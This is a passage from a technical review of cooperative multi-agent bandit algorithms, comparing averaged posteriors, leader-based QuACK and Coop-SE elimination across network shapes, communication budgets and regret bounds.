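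A separate experiment varied the degree of pooling while keeping the base algorithm the same. QuACK and a rival leader-based algorithm both used a version of UCB that discounts extreme rewards. They were tested on rings and grids of 16, 36 and 64 agents, with five arms whose rewards have such heavy tails that their variance is infinite. The rival splits the network into groups, each with its own leader. Howson and colleagues expected it to beat QuACK with one leader and lose with two or four, and the simulations matched their predictions. Splitting the network means that each group has to collect its own evidence against the bad arms, and isolated learning is the extreme case, with as many groups as agents.

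### What the averages can hide

None of these results shows the regret of a specific agent. Lalitha and Goldsmith plot per-agent regret. Howson and colleagues plot group regret, with a band that covers the middle 95% of the 100 runs. The band shows how much group regret varies between runs, so it doesn't show how agents within a network differ.

A single unlucky agent would barely change the average regret. If one of 196 agents got stuck on an arm of mean 0.45 for 10,000 rounds, its regret would be 500, more than that of an agent choosing at random, but the average would rise by only 2.6. On a ring, such an agent would eventually receive enough data from its neighbours to recover, so agents are unlikely to stay stuck permanently. It is quite possible for them to get stuck temporarily, because a few early failures of the best arm count heavily near the agent that observed them. On a star or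 grid, where positions differ, some agents may also do systematically worse than others.

A plot of the worst agent's regret beside that of isolated agents would show directly whether cooperating agents beat isolated ones. This comparison matters most when each agent serves its own users or patients, because a low network average does not help those assigned to the worst agent.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

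Apart from Howson and colleagues' 2025 paper, no independent replication of Lalitha and Goldsmith's results seems to have been published by late 2026. In particular, nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with isolated Thompson Sampling. Several newer papers include agents that learn alone, but those agents use other algorithms, in settings where isolation has further drawbacks.

*Learning to Coordinate Under Threshold Rewards* (2025) studies arms that give a reward only if enough agents pull them together. The most valuable arm required all three agents. Over 30 runs, UCB1 agents that shared their observations had lower team regret than independent UCB1 agents. Both did worse than an algorithm that also learned how many agents each arm needs. The result supports sharing, but independent agents in this game also lose reward through poor coordination, which doesn't matter when each agent's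 reward depends only on the arm it pulls.

In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026), four agents with different preferences choose among five arms, aiming for an outcome that is fair to all of them. Without gossip, the agents did not reach sublinear regret in 1,500 rounds, meaning their loss per round did not visibly fall. They could still exchange preferences, so they were not fully isolated. Their failure also does not imply that isolated agents with identical arms would fail, since a Thompson Sampling agent can find the best arm from its own rewards. The experiment had only 15 trials, and its error bars show a quarter of a standard deviation, or about one standard error, which makes the differences look more certain than 95% intervals would.

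*Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (Hu, Wang and Chen, 2026) comes closer to the setting here, with agents on a graph who all face the same arms, but an adversary corrupts rewards or some agents send false messages. The experiments ran 50 trials and included two strong baselines in which every agent learns alone. The paper cites averaged posteriors but does not test them, so its experiments do not show how they compare with isolated agents when some of the data is false.

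## How does the shape of the network change the gain?

Averaging posteriors and copying a leader that runs Thompson Sampling both lead to the same long-run regret of C·ln T / N per agent on every connected graph. The part of each bound that depends on the graph does not grow with T, so cooperation beats learning alone on any connected graph if the run is long enough, and how long it must be depends on the shape of the network.

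### Four graphs with 64 agents

Sixty-four agents can form a complete graph, an 8 × 8 grid, a ring, or a star with 63 leaves linked only to a hub.

Agents who average also need weights. Lalitha and Goldsmith, Martínez-Rubio and colleagues and Howson and colleagues all use the same recipe in their simulations:

W = I − L/(d_max + 1).

Here I is the identity matrix and L is the graph Laplacian, which has each agent's number of neighbours on its diagonal and −1 for every link. This is the method described earlier with κ = d_max/(d_max + 1), where d_max is again the largest number of neighbours any agent has. Each neighbour's number therefore gets a weight of 1/(d_max + 1).

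The eigenvalues of L are known for all four graphs, so the spectral gap is easy to calculate. The table lists the gap, the distances, and the number of times an agent counts its own new reward after one merge when it raises the likelihood to the power N.

| Graph | Links | Spectral gap | Merges to halve the slowest error | Diameter | Mean distance | Times an agent counts its own new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
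| Complete | 2,016 | 1 | 1 (no error left) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grid | 112 | 0.030 | 22 | 14 | 5.3 | 13 to 38 |
| Star | 63 | 0.016 | 44 | 2 | 2.0 | 63 (hub: 1) |
| Ring | 64 | 0.0032 | 216 | 32 | 16.3 | 21 |

The star is almost as good as the complete graph by diameter and mean distance, but it is worse than the grid by spectral gap and the worst of the four graphs by the last column. Distance determines how soon a reward can reach another agent, and the spectral gap determines how soon the reward has nearly the same weight everywhere, which can take much longer.

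The disagreement widens as networks grow. Martínez-Rubio and colleagues note that one over the spectral gap grows as N² on a ring and as N on a grid, and stays bounded on an expander, a sparse graph without bottlenecks. On a star it is exactly N, so by this measure a star scales like a grid. But the mean distance stays below 2 on a star, while it grows as √N on a grid and as N on a ring.

Lalitha and Goldsmith estimate that every agent's posterior comes close to the centralized one after on the order of N·ln N / (1 − λ_2) rounds, which is 83,000 on the ring if we ignore the unknown constant. But this expression is the quantity Ñ from their proof, which bounds an error in pulls rather than a time in rounds. Dropping the factor N gives about 1,300 rounds on the ring, which is closer to the time averaging takes.

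It is also unclear whether the spectral gap is the measure that matters most in short runs. Lalitha and Goldsmith simulated 64 agents on four graphs and found that regret fell as connectivity rose, with the grid, which they describe as the least connected, having the highest regret. Two of the other graphs arrange the agents in a circle and link each to three or five neighbours "to the left and right". If three neighbours means three on each side, that circle has a spectral gap of 0.019, smaller than the grid's, and a slightly longer mean distance between agents. But an agent on this circle counts its own new reward only 9 times, compared with an average of 19 on the grid. Early overcounting may therefore have affected regret more than the spectral gap did over those 800 rounds, although one simulation is not enough to establish this.

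### Why averaging does badly on a star

With the weights above, the hub of a 64-agent star gives a weight of 1/64 to every number in the network, including its own. After each merge, the hub, which is one hop from every leaf, holds the exact network average, so its posterior is the one a centralized learner would have.

The leaves make little use of the hub's parameters. In each round, a leaf gives them a weight of 1/64 and its own parameters a weight of 63/64, or 1 − 1/N. It therefore closes only 1/64 of the gap between them per round and needs 44 rounds to close half.

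Multiplying out the powers of W shows that, after m merges, a reward that a leaf collects counts 1 + 62·(63/64)^(m−1) times at that leaf, once at the hub, and 1 − (63/64)^(m−1) times at every other leaf. The last column of the next table gives the same count for an agent on a ring of 64.

| Merges | At the leaf that collected it | At the hub | At another leaf | At its source on a ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
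| 1 | 63 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| 10 | 55 | 1 | 0.13 | 9.7 |
| 100 | 14 | 1 | 0.79 | 3.1 |
| 300 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.8 |

For roughly the first 270 merges, a leaf of the star overcounts its own reward more than an agent on the ring does, even though the star's spectral gap is five times as large. Early in a run, a leaf behaves much like an isolated agent that records each of its rewards 63 times, so one early failure can lead it to stop choosing the best arm, as can happen on the ring of 100.

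Better weights cannot solve this as long as the columns of W sum to one, a condition that keeps averaging from losing or duplicating rewards. Under this condition, the weights that all agents give to the hub's number add up to one, so the 63 leaves can give it at most 1/63 each on average.

The weight that a leaf keeps for itself grows with the size of the star, which probably explains why QuACK beat averaged posteriors only on the larger stars that Howson and colleagues tested. This is an inference from the matrix, since they did not examine where the regret came from.

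A leader at the hub avoids the problem because the leaves copy its decision instead of blending in 1/64 of its posterior. Instructions and rewards each take one round, as on a complete graph, where the leader does not use the 1,953 links between followers. However, the hub must handle messages from 63 agents in every round, and if it fails, the leaves cannot communicate under any algorithm.

### The same graphs under the regret bounds

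The next table gives the network terms of three regret bounds, meaning the parts that depend on the graph. The values are per agent, for the 17-arm instance. QuACK's network term is 3·D/N times the sum of the gaps, where D is the sum of all agents' distances to the best-placed leader. For averaged posteriors, the table uses ε = 1 and leaves out the remainder, which is far larger still.

| Graph | D | QuACK | DDUCB | Averaged posteriors |
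|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 63 | 19 | 45 | 719 |
| Star | 63 | 19 | 1,735 | 46,000 |
| Grid | 256 | 77 | 1,236 | 23,600 |
| Ring | 1,024 | 307 | 3,847 | 224,000 |

At T = 10,000, an isolated agent has a regret of 160. QuACK's guaranteed regret, including the centralized regret of 3.6 per agent, is about seven times lower on the complete graph and the star, and about two times lower on the grid. On the ring, there is no guaranteed gain until about 66 million rounds. Using the sharper factor of 2 instead of 3 would still leave a guaranteed regret of 205 on the ring, above the isolated agent's 160.

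These figures are upper bounds, and actual regret on the ring may be much lower. The bound adds the full delay once for each of the sixteen inferior arms, which assumes that the leader's last instruction to pull each arm always reaches the followers at the worst possible time.

The other two bounds depend on the spectral gap and therefore rank the star below the grid. Howson and colleagues compare their bound for QuACK with DDUCB's on the star and conclude that theirs is smaller. They drop a factor of 3 in QuACK's additive term, multiplying the sum of the gaps by N + 2 where their own corollary gives 3N. Their conclusion still holds, because they show that DDUCB's term is more than 7N. DDUCB's term grows as N^1.5·ln N on a star, and with 64 agents it is about 17,300, compared with 192 for QuACK.

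The QuACK paper's argument for regular graphs, in which all agents have equally many neighbours, is weaker. It bounds QuACK's term below DDUCB's term divided by √(2·ln(1/λ_2)). On the ring of 64 this divisor is 0.08, so QuACK's term could be twelve times as large as DDUCB's and still satisfy the bound. The bound is least informative on poorly connected graphs, where the paper suggests that QuACK has the advantage. Direct calculation does support that suggestion on the ring. For large N, QuACK's term is about 0.75·N² times the sum of the gaps, while DDUCB's is about 1.17·N²·ln(44N) times that sum.

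### Links that come and go

So far, every link has worked in every round. In *Distributed Multi-Agent Bandits Over Erdős-Rényi Random Networks*, links appear at random. A fixed, connected base graph lists the possible links, and each one appears in a given round with probability p, independently of the others. The network can be disconnected in most rounds. An earlier analysis by Xu and Klabjan covered only complete base graphs and needed p well above one half, so that the network was almost always connected.

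Each arm's mean can also differ between agents, and all agents look for the arm that is best on average over the network. An isolated agent might settle on the wrong arm forever, so these results do not measure a gain over isolated learning on identical arms, but they do show how the base graph affects agents who average.

The group regret of the paper's elimination algorithm is at most of order

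Σ_k ln T / Δ_k + N²·ln T / (p·a) + K·N²·ln(NT) / p,

where a is the algebraic connectivity of the base graph, the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian. For the graphs above, a is 64 for the complete graph, 1 for the star, 0.15 for the grid and 0.0096 for the ring. This measure ranks the star above the grid. The spectral gap reverses the order because it divides a by d_max + 1, which is 64 on the star and only 5 on the grid.

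The middle term is the regret added by averaging. The lemma used to prove the theorem includes this regret once for every inferior arm, so the term should probably have another factor of K.

The last term comes from elimination. An agent discards any arm that one of its current neighbours has discarded. Until every agent has discarded the arm, agents choose from different sets and their pull counts diverge. With high probability, an elimination crosses each link within about 2·ln(NT)/p rounds. The proof allows for N hops on any graph, but a complete base graph needs only one, which reduces the term to K·N·ln T / p. The same step would work with the diameter in place of N, making the star's term about twice that of the complete graph instead of 64 times.

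The network's share of this bound grows with ln T, but nobody has proved that it must. The paper argues informally that group regret on a ring must be at least of order N²/p, because information needs about N/p rounds to reach everyone. This lower bound does not grow with T. The argument also cannot hold for agents with identical arms, because on a long enough ring they could have less regret than that by ignoring one another. Howson and colleagues likewise list graph-dependent lower bounds as an open problem.

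The constants are again large. Suppose 64 agents use this elimination rule on the grid, with 17 arms and links that never fail. After 10,000 rounds, each agent has pulled every arm about 588 times. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the confidence intervals still extend more than 50 on either side of the estimates, so no agent would have discarded an arm.

The simulations show the effect of the base graph more directly. They used p = 0.9 and circular graphs in which each agent had between 2 and 14 possible neighbours.

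| Possible neighbours | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average regret | 751 | 256 | 166 | 134 | 122 | 115 | 112 |

Going from two neighbours to four accounts for more than three-quarters of the total improvement. Regret also grows with 1/p in the simulations, which matches the bound.

A dense network can lose most of its links and still mix well. With weights of 1/64, a complete graph of 64 agents has an average spectral gap of 0.1 when 90% of its links fail, three times the gap of an intact grid. In Lalitha and Goldsmith's link-failure tests on this graph, regret was the same at low failure rates as with no failures.

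Random pairwise gossip led to higher regret than fixed networks. Disagreement among the 64 agents shrinks about half as fast under gossip as on the star, where 63 links are active in every round.

### Choosing the weights

A graph's spectral gap depends on the weights as well as the links. Howson and colleagues point out that choosing W is not trivial even for someone who knows the whole network, and that heuristics are common. The next table compares three of them on the same graphs. The random-network algorithm uses I − L/N, here with links that never fail. In the last column, only one randomly chosen link is active per round, and the two agents it connects average their numbers equally. *Federated Bandit* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) combines this scheme with UCB for agents whose rewards differ.

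| Graph | I − L/(d_max + 1) | I − L/N | One random link per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.016 |
| Grid | 0.030 | 0.0024 | 0.00068 |
| Star | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.0079 |
| Ring | 0.0032 | 0.00015 | 0.000075 |

The recipe with d_max requires every agent to know the largest number of neighbours any agent has. Agents can find it by repeatedly passing on the largest value they have heard, which takes as many rounds as the diameter. Using N instead avoids this search, but makes mixing 13 times slower on the grid and 21 times slower on the ring. Averaging over one link at a time needs no knowledge of the network and very little communication, but it is by far the slowest on sparse graphs.

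The star mixes more slowly than the grid under the d_max recipe but faster under the other two. Calling one graph better connected therefore means little for averaging unless the weights are specified.

Tuning the weights helps only a little on the worst graphs. On the ring, the best symmetric weights raise the spectral gap from 0.0032 to 0.0048. Accelerated averaging, which DDUCB uses, helps far more, cutting the wait for well-mixed data on this ring from about 2,250 rounds to 100. If the agents' lower bound on the spectral gap is too low, they wait longer than necessary, but the guarantee still holds with the longer wait in place of C.

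All the averaging algorithms also need N, which agents can estimate by averaging. In a procedure that Martínez-Rubio and colleagues describe, every agent draws a random number, and the agents pass on the smallest one, u. They then average their values, with the agent that drew u starting at u and all others at 0, so each agent's value tends to u/N. Dividing u by that value gives an estimate of N.

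How soon the estimate of N is usable depends on the shape of the network. Suppose a leaf of the 64-agent star drew u. After 45 merges, the hub's estimate is exactly 64, but the leaf that drew u estimates 2 and the other leaves estimate 128. For averaged posteriors, the overestimate is the dangerous one. Martínez-Rubio and colleagues suggest that agents share their estimates and use the lowest and highest as bounds on N. DDUCB uses the lower bound in the confidence bonus and the upper bound in the waiting time.

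On random networks, agents may not know p either. The random-network algorithm can start by having each agent watch one of its possible links and pull arms at random until it has a reliable estimate of p. With T = 10,000, this takes about 330 rounds if p is 0.5 but about 8,300 if p is 0.1, which is most of the run.

A leader-based network needs no weights and no spectral gap. Its agents need unique identifiers, links that keep working, and the value of N, which they use to determine when their search for the shortest routes is complete. Martínez-Rubio and colleagues exclude such routes from their setting because they want methods that could extend to changing or unreliable networks. If a link fails, an agent that averages can carry on, but a follower that loses its route to the leader receives no instructions until the agents compute new routes.

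## How much can each agent gain at best, and with how little communication?

Most of the regret bounds so far cover only the network as a whole. The strongest known guarantee for each agent applies to an algorithm that eliminates arms instead of sampling from posteriors.

### Forwarding eliminations along with rewards

Barnea and colleagues analyse Coop-SE, short for Cooperative Successive Elimination. Every agent starts with all K arms and does the following in each round:

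1. It drops every arm that an incoming message reports as eliminated.
2. For each remaining arm, it averages all the rewards it has seen, its own and other agents', and puts an interval of ±√(2·ln(3NTK)/n) around the average, where n is the number of those rewards.
3. It drops any arm whose interval lies entirely below another arm's interval.
4. It pulls the next remaining arm in a fixed rotation.
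5. It sends its neighbours the new reward, its new eliminations and everything it received in the previous round.

An agent needs to know N and T, but both appear only inside a logarithm, so a generous guess costs little. It needs no other knowledge of the graph. Earlier algorithms had already combined these steps, and the new part is the analysis. Write R = Σ_k ln T / Δ_k, which is the order of a good agent's regret when it learns alone. With Coop-SE, the regret of every agent is at most of order

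R/N + K² + K·√(ln T).

The first term is the isolated regret divided by the number of agents. The other two depend on neither the graph nor the gaps.

### Why distance drops out

The 17-arm instance with gaps of 0.4 helps explain why an agent at the end of a long line does as well as one in a complete graph. Suppose 10,000 agents on a ring run for at most 10,000 rounds. After τ rounds, an agent holds exactly τ² rewards: its own τ, plus τ − d from each of the two agents d hops away.

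If each arm's average reward equals its true mean, the agent can drop a bad arm after about 8·ln(3NTK)/Δ² rewards from each arm. Here that is 1,118 per arm, or about 19,000 across all 17 arms. The agent has that many after 138 rounds, when its regret is about 52. By then its data has come from 275 of the 10,000 agents, and the rest have had no effect on its regret.

If the gaps are only 0.2, the agent needs four times as many rewards. Its data grows with the square of time, so collecting them takes twice as long. Each bad pull loses half as much reward, though, so the loss is again about 52. For the same reason, the last two terms of the bound do not include the gaps.

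On a ring of 64 agents, each agent hears from all the others after 32 rounds, long before it can drop an arm. From then on it receives 64 rewards per round. It needs about 246 rounds in total and loses about 93 in reward, compared with about 231 rounds and 87 in reward on a complete graph.

In a real run, agents drop arms at different times, and an agent that has dropped an arm supplies no more data on it. The proof therefore follows one agent and splits its run into stages, each ending when that agent drops an arm. In a stage of τ rounds, any other agent within τ/4 hops has received word, by the end of the first quarter, of every arm the first agent dropped before the stage began. It also cannot have dropped a further arm before the midpoint, because the message would have reached the first agent by the end of the third quarter and ended the stage early. So throughout the second quarter,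 all agents within τ/4 hops rotate through the same arms, and their rewards reach the first agent before the stage ends.

A connected graph has at least min(N, τ/4) agents that close. A stage with K_j remaining arms therefore provides at least about min(N, τ/4)·τ/(8K_j) rewards for each arm, and an arm with gap Δ is eliminated after at most about 32·ln(3NTK)/Δ² rewards. Long stages, in which data from all N agents arrives, contribute the R/N term. In shorter stages, the amount of data grows with τ², the gap cancels as it did on the ring, and the total contribution is of order K·√(ln T). The argument fails for stages of fewer than 16K rounds, but there are at most K of them, so they add at most 16K². If agents choose among their remaining arms at random instead of in rotation, K ln T replaces the last two terms, which is better when K is much larger than ln T.

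Barnea and colleagues contrast Coop-SE with gossip algorithms, which try to bring all agents to the same averages. Coop-SE's agents can hold different averages as long as nearby agents have similar sets of surviving arms.

### What a diameter term would cost

Barnea and colleagues also analyse a simpler scheme in which agents ignore all data until it is diam rounds old, where diam is the network's diameter. By then everyone has received it, so all agents use the same data and pull the same arms. Each agent's regret is at most of order R/N + diam·ln K + K. On a ring the diameter is N/2, so beyond a certain size, adding agents makes this bound worse.

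The next table compares the two bounds on rings, omitting all constants. It assumes five arms, four of them with a gap of 0.0083, and a billion rounds, so R is about 10,000.

| Agents on the ring | Waiting for the diameter | Coop-SE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,013 | 1,025 |
| 100 | 186 | 148 |
| 1,000 | 820 | 58 |
| 10,000 | 8,053 | 49 |

The Coop-SE column uses a refinement of the theorem that replaces K² + K·√(ln T) with K·diam whenever K·diam is smaller. The agents do not need to know the diameter to benefit from this.

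The constants are large, however. With them, Coop-SE's bound is

512·Σ_k ln(3NTK)/(N·Δ_k) + 64·K·√(ln(3NTK)) + 16·K² + 1.

For 64 agents in the 17-arm instance at T = 10,000, the middle two terms of the bound alone come to about 9,150, although no agent's regret can exceed 4,000. The factor of 512 does not shrink as T grows. With fewer than about 1,200 agents, the bound on this instance never falls below the leading term of isolated Thompson Sampling at any T. Barnea and colleagues report no experiments. The ring calculation suggests that actual regret is about 90 per agent, far below the bound. That would be lower than the 160 of an isolated agent but much higher than the centralized 3.6, because the elimination intervals are much wider than a posterior needs to be.

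### The floor under individual regret

More agents cannot push every agent's regret to zero. For any algorithm and any N, K and T, Barnea and colleagues show that there is a network and a set of arms for which some agent's regret is at least of order

√(KT/N) + √K.

The first part is the worst case over all gaps and holds even on a complete graph. For an agent learning alone, it is √(KT) instead. Coop-SE's bound, also in the worst case over all gaps, is √(KT·ln T/N) + K² + K·√(ln T).

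The second part comes from a line of agents and K arms, one of which always gives reward 1 while the rest always give 0. In τ rounds, on the order of τ² rewards reach an agent, as on the ring. If τ is below about √K/10, the agent has information on at most one arm in a hundred, so with probability at least 0.99 it has not heard of the good arm and has lost 1 in every round. Adding agents further down the line does not change this. On a large grid, on the order of τ³ rewards reach an agent, so the same argument would give a lower bound of order K^(1/3). Barnea and colleagues state the weaker K^(1/4).

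The theorem can only guarantee that at least one agent does this badly. If there are at least K agents and each pulls a single arm for the whole run, with every arm covered, the agent assigned to the best arm has no regret.

Past a certain size, adding more agents barely helps on a sparse graph. In the five-arm example, Coop-SE's bound flattens out at roughly 200 agents, where R/N has shrunk to the size of the other terms. The lowest achievable regret per agent is still an open question, because the √K lower bound is far below the K² term in Coop-SE's bound. With 17 arms, the lower bound is below 1, while the K² term is 289 before constants.

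### One neighbour is enough in the long run

Zhu and colleagues prove a different kind of individual guarantee, which compares each agent with itself. Their network version of KL-UCB does not need N, T or the spectral gap. Each agent sends its neighbours two numbers per arm: its estimate of the mean and the largest pull count it has heard of. It updates the estimate by gossip averaging and adds the latest change in its own average reward. If its own pull count for any arm is at least K below the largest count it has heard of for that arm, it must pull such an arm. Otherwise it follows the KL-UCB rule with a narrower confidence bound, which its neighbours' data justify.

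Let b_i count agent i and its neighbours. As T grows, the agent's regret divided by ln T is at most

(1+ς) · 3/(2·b_i) · Σ_k Δ_k / d(μ_k, μ_1),

where ς is a positive constant that the agent can set close to zero. An isolated agent running KL-UCB reaches the Lai–Robbins value, as isolated Thompson Sampling does for Bernoulli arms, so the baseline here is a strong one. With one neighbour, b_i is 2 and the bound is a quarter below that value. On a ring it is half. Agents who know N can use it in place of b_i and get a factor of about 1.5/N on any connected graph.

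Zhu and colleagues also conclude that agents with more neighbours have lower regret, but the catch-up rule seems to rule this out when agents have different numbers of neighbours. The rule keeps all agents' pull counts for an arm within a fixed distance of one another, whatever T is. On a star, each leaf has one neighbour and explores until it has pulled an inferior arm about 0.75·ln T/d times. The hub must then pull that arm almost as often, but with 64 agents the theorem's bound on the hub's count is 32 times lower. The guarantee for the worst-connected agents does not have this problem, and it extends to all the others because the counts stay close together. Every agent with a neighbour should therefore eventually have lower regret than it would alone.

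"Eventually" may be a long time, because the finite-time version of the theorem allows at least 4(K² + 2KN + N) pulls of each inferior arm. With K = 17 arms and N = 64 agents, that is 10,116 pulls, more than an agent makes in total over 10,000 rounds.

### Lower bounds that depend on the network

The √(KT/N) lower bound applies to every graph, including the complete one. *One More Step Towards Reality* (Madhushani, Dubey and colleagues, 2021) proves two lower bounds on group regret that take the graph into account. Both hold up to a constant factor for the worst-case gaps.

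The first lower bound holds for any algorithm and is of order √(KN·(T + δ)), where δ is an agent's total distance to all the others, averaged over the agents. For 64 agents, δ is 63 on a complete graph and 1,024 on a ring, so at T = 10,000 the bounds for the two graphs differ by less than 5%. The bound cannot be right on very long rings, where δ is about N²/4. It would make each agent's regret grow at least as fast as √(KN), but Coop-SE's guarantee grows with N only through logarithms.

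The second is more restrictive, but it applies only to agents who treat messages as extra data and do not coordinate their choices. This includes Thompson Sampling agents who share rewards and draw their samples independently. The group regret of such agents is at least of order √(α·KNT), where α is N divided by one plus the average number of agents whose messages reach a given agent. Isolated agents have α = N, so the gain over isolation is at most of order √(N/α). On a ring of 64 agents, this limits the gain to about 1.7 if messages reach only direct neighbours, 3.3 if they travel five hops, and 8 if they reach everyone. Zerefa and colleagues guarantee a gain of √2 on a ring with direct sharing, which is close to the limit, constants aside.

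An agent whose messages travel far gains more but also has to send more, as in Coop-SE, where agents forward every reward.

### Sharing only exploratory pulls

Much of this traffic is of little use. Every agent pulls the best arm constantly and soon knows its mean well, so it learns little from its neighbours' pulls of it. Results from inferior arms are more useful because they spare the neighbours from pulling those arms themselves. A good algorithm pulls inferior arms only about ln T times, so there are few such results to send.

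Madhushani and Leonard (2021), in *When to Call Your Neighbor?*, turn this into a protocol called ComEx, for "communicate when exploring". An agent sends its reward only if it pulled an arm other than the one with the highest average in its own data before the pull. The new reward therefore doesn't affect whether it is sent, which keeps the shared data unbiased.

Combined with UCB and direct sharing, ComEx has a group regret of order θ·Σ_k ln T/Δ_k plus a term that does not grow with T, where θ is the clique cover number. Sharing every reward gives the same order. The number of messages the group sends is at most of order

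(N/Δ_min² + θ·Σ_k 1/Δ_k²) · ln T,

again plus a constant, where Δ_min is the smallest gap. Sharing every reward takes NT messages. Forwarding the messages over several hops lowers θ, because agents within that range count as linked, but each message is then sent many times over.

The saving depends heavily on the gaps. If the smallest gap is 0.05, the message bound allows each agent more than 15,000 messages in 10,000 rounds, so it guarantees no saving at that horizon. *Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* also lists ComEx's individual regret as of order K ln T, which is no better than the guarantee for an agent learning alone.

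Madhushani and Leonard also describe a Thompson Sampling version. Each agent computes its posterior from its own rewards and the ones it receives, samples as usual, and sends or forwards only exploratory results. They leave its theoretical analysis to future work. In their simulation, 100 agents on dense random graphs (link probability 0.7) played ten Gaussian arms for 500 rounds. Regret was of the same order as with full communication, and the number of messages grew logarithmically.

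The simulation was an easy test because the best arm had mean 11, the others had mean 10, and the variance was 1. In the first round nobody has data, so nine agents in ten pull an inferior arm and the group loses about 90. The vertical axis of the plot runs to about 150, so the first round accounts for most of the regret. After that round the network has about ten rewards from each arm, enough to estimate each mean to within about 0.3. The simulation therefore gives little evidence about how ComEx works with Thompson Sampling when the gaps are small or the graph is sparse.

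### Shorter messages and fewer rounds

Barnea and colleagues reduce Coop-SE's communication in two ways while still covering every agent.

The first is to make messages shorter. If agents communicate only along a spanning tree, a subset of the links that connects all agents without loops, no reward reaches an agent twice. Agents can then add up the rewards and counts for each arm instead of forwarding every reward separately. They also send information about just one arm per round, in rotation, so a message needs only on the order of ln(NK) bits. Each agent starts the rotation at a point that depends on its distance from the root of the tree, so information about an arm reaches the next agent exactly when that agent is due to send information about the same arm. The information waits only once, for at most K rounds, when it stops travelling towards the root and starts travelling away from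 it.

Restricting communication to a tree can make paths much longer (on a ring, two neighbours can end up N − 1 hops apart), but the order of the regret bound stays the same because the bound doesn't depend on the graph. The agents do have to agree on the tree before they start.

The second way is to communicate less often. The agents work in phases whose length doubles, and in phase i they form groups of at least 2^i agents, or one group of the whole network if it has fewer. Each phase has three steps of equal length. First, agents send their data up to the root of their group. Then the root decides which arms remain and passes the decision down. Finally, everyone pulls the remaining arms without communicating. A run of 10,000 rounds contains about ten phases, and an agent sends messages in only a few rounds of each.

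Here the saving does increase regret. The R/N term grows by a factor of ln K (2.8 for 17 arms), because agents choose each phase's arms using data from the previous phase, when the pulls may have been split among more arms. The remaining terms become K·ln K·ln T. Nobody has yet achieved near-optimal regret with messages this short and this few rounds.

On a complete graph, agents can do better still. In the elimination algorithm of *Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits*, all agents pull the same arm at the same time. Each agent stores the network's average reward for that arm from the last exchange and estimates the current average by assuming that the others' new rewards resemble its own. It starts a new exchange only if this estimate differs too much from the stored average. The total number of messages does not grow with T.

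*Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits with Limited Communication* (2021) saves communication but can have a weaker regret guarantee than learning alone. Its messages need only on the order of ln K bits, and its guarantee covers every agent. According to Barnea and colleagues, its regret bound is of order √((K/N + d_max)·diam³·T), where d_max is the largest number of neighbours. For 17 arms and a ring of 64 agents, that is about 66 times the √(KT) of an isolated agent, ignoring constants.

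| Scheme | Communication | Order of each agent's regret |
|---|---|---|
| Coop-SE | Every reward forwarded, every round | R/N + K² + K·√(ln T) |
| Coop-SE, short messages | About ln(NK) bits per message, every round | The same |
| Coop-SE, few rounds | Messages in about ln T rounds | ln K·R/N + K·ln K·ln T |
| Elimination with exchanges on demand, complete graph only | About KN·ln(1/Δ_min) messages in total | R/N |
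| ComEx with UCB | Group sends about ln T messages, times a factor that depends on the gaps | K ln T (the group bound is stronger) |

### Which results cover Thompson Sampling?

None of the upper bounds in that table covers Thompson Sampling. Coop-SE, its variants and the on-demand scheme eliminate arms, and the proofs for ComEx and for Zhu and colleagues' algorithms cover UCB rules. The lower bound of Barnea and colleagues applies to every algorithm, including Thompson Sampling.

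Thompson Sampling does have weaker guarantees for individual agents. In QuACK, every follower's regret stays close to that of a leader running Thompson Sampling. The difference is at most 13 on a ring of 64 agents with reward gaps of 0.4, but this bound grows with distance from the leader. The shared random numbers in the 2026 paper by Barnea and colleagues give every agent the same regret, but that setting has no communication graph, so every agent has all the data at once.

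No diameter-free bound that holds for every Thompson Sampling agent seems to have appeared by late 2026. In the Coop-SE paper, Barnea and colleagues list this as an open problem and explain why their proof doesn't extend to Thompson Sampling. Elimination pulls all surviving arms equally often, so two agents with the same surviving arms pull each of them at the same rate, even if their averages differ. A Thompson Sampling agent may pull a doubtful arm once in twenty rounds while its neighbour, with a slightly different posterior, pulls it once in a thousand. The first agent then can't rely on nearby agents for steady data about that arm, and the proof step that counts rewards per stage fails.

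The agents could synchronize by sharing their random numbers and using only data old enough to have reached everyone. They would then all hold the same posterior and pull the same arm, but waiting for that data would put the diameter back into the bound.

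## Can agents who share honestly do worse than agents who learn alone?

Honest sharing can hurt agents that run a bandit algorithm. An agent free to ignore its neighbours can never be worse off for hearing from them, but a bandit algorithm follows a fixed rule, which may work well on an agent's own data and choose badly once true data from others arrives. This happens mainly when the shared data leads agents to stop exploring, or when messages leave out the information neighbours need most. Thompson Sampling guards against lost exploration because its random draws keep returning to uncertain arms, but no rule for choosing arms can recover information missing from the messages.

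### Too much data about the best arm

Madhushani and Leonard (2020), in *It Doesn't Get Better and Here's Why*, studied N UCB agents who share data about only the best arm. These agents' group regret is at most of order N·ln T + N·ln N, compared with N·ln T for agents who share nothing. Sharing data about all arms is much better than sharing nothing, but not as good as sharing data about only the inferior arms.

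A larger upper bound does not by itself prove higher regret. The extra term also doesn't grow with T, and it is smaller than N·ln T in any run with more rounds than agents. But the rule itself shows how the harm arises. In the ComEx paper, Madhushani and Leonard use the bonus

σ · √(2(ξ+1) · ln t / n),

where n is the number of rewards the agent has seen from the arm and ξ > 1 sets how much it explores. For rewards between 0 and 1, with ξ close to 1, this is about √(ln t / n). Over time, the UCB rule keeps the sum of average and bonus nearly level across the arms. Neighbours' data about the best arm shrinks that arm's bonus and leaves the other bonuses as they were. The agent then has to pull the inferior arms more often before their bonuses shrink to match.

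Suppose 64 agents on a complete graph play two arms with means 0.5 and 0.4 for 1,000 rounds. If every average equals the true mean, setting the two sums equal gives the following figures.

| What the agents share | Pulls of the inferior arm, per agent | Per-agent regret |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 187 | 18.7 |
| Data about the best arm | 522 | 52.2 |
| All data | 8.9 | 0.9 |
| Data about the inferior arm | 3.2 | 0.3 |

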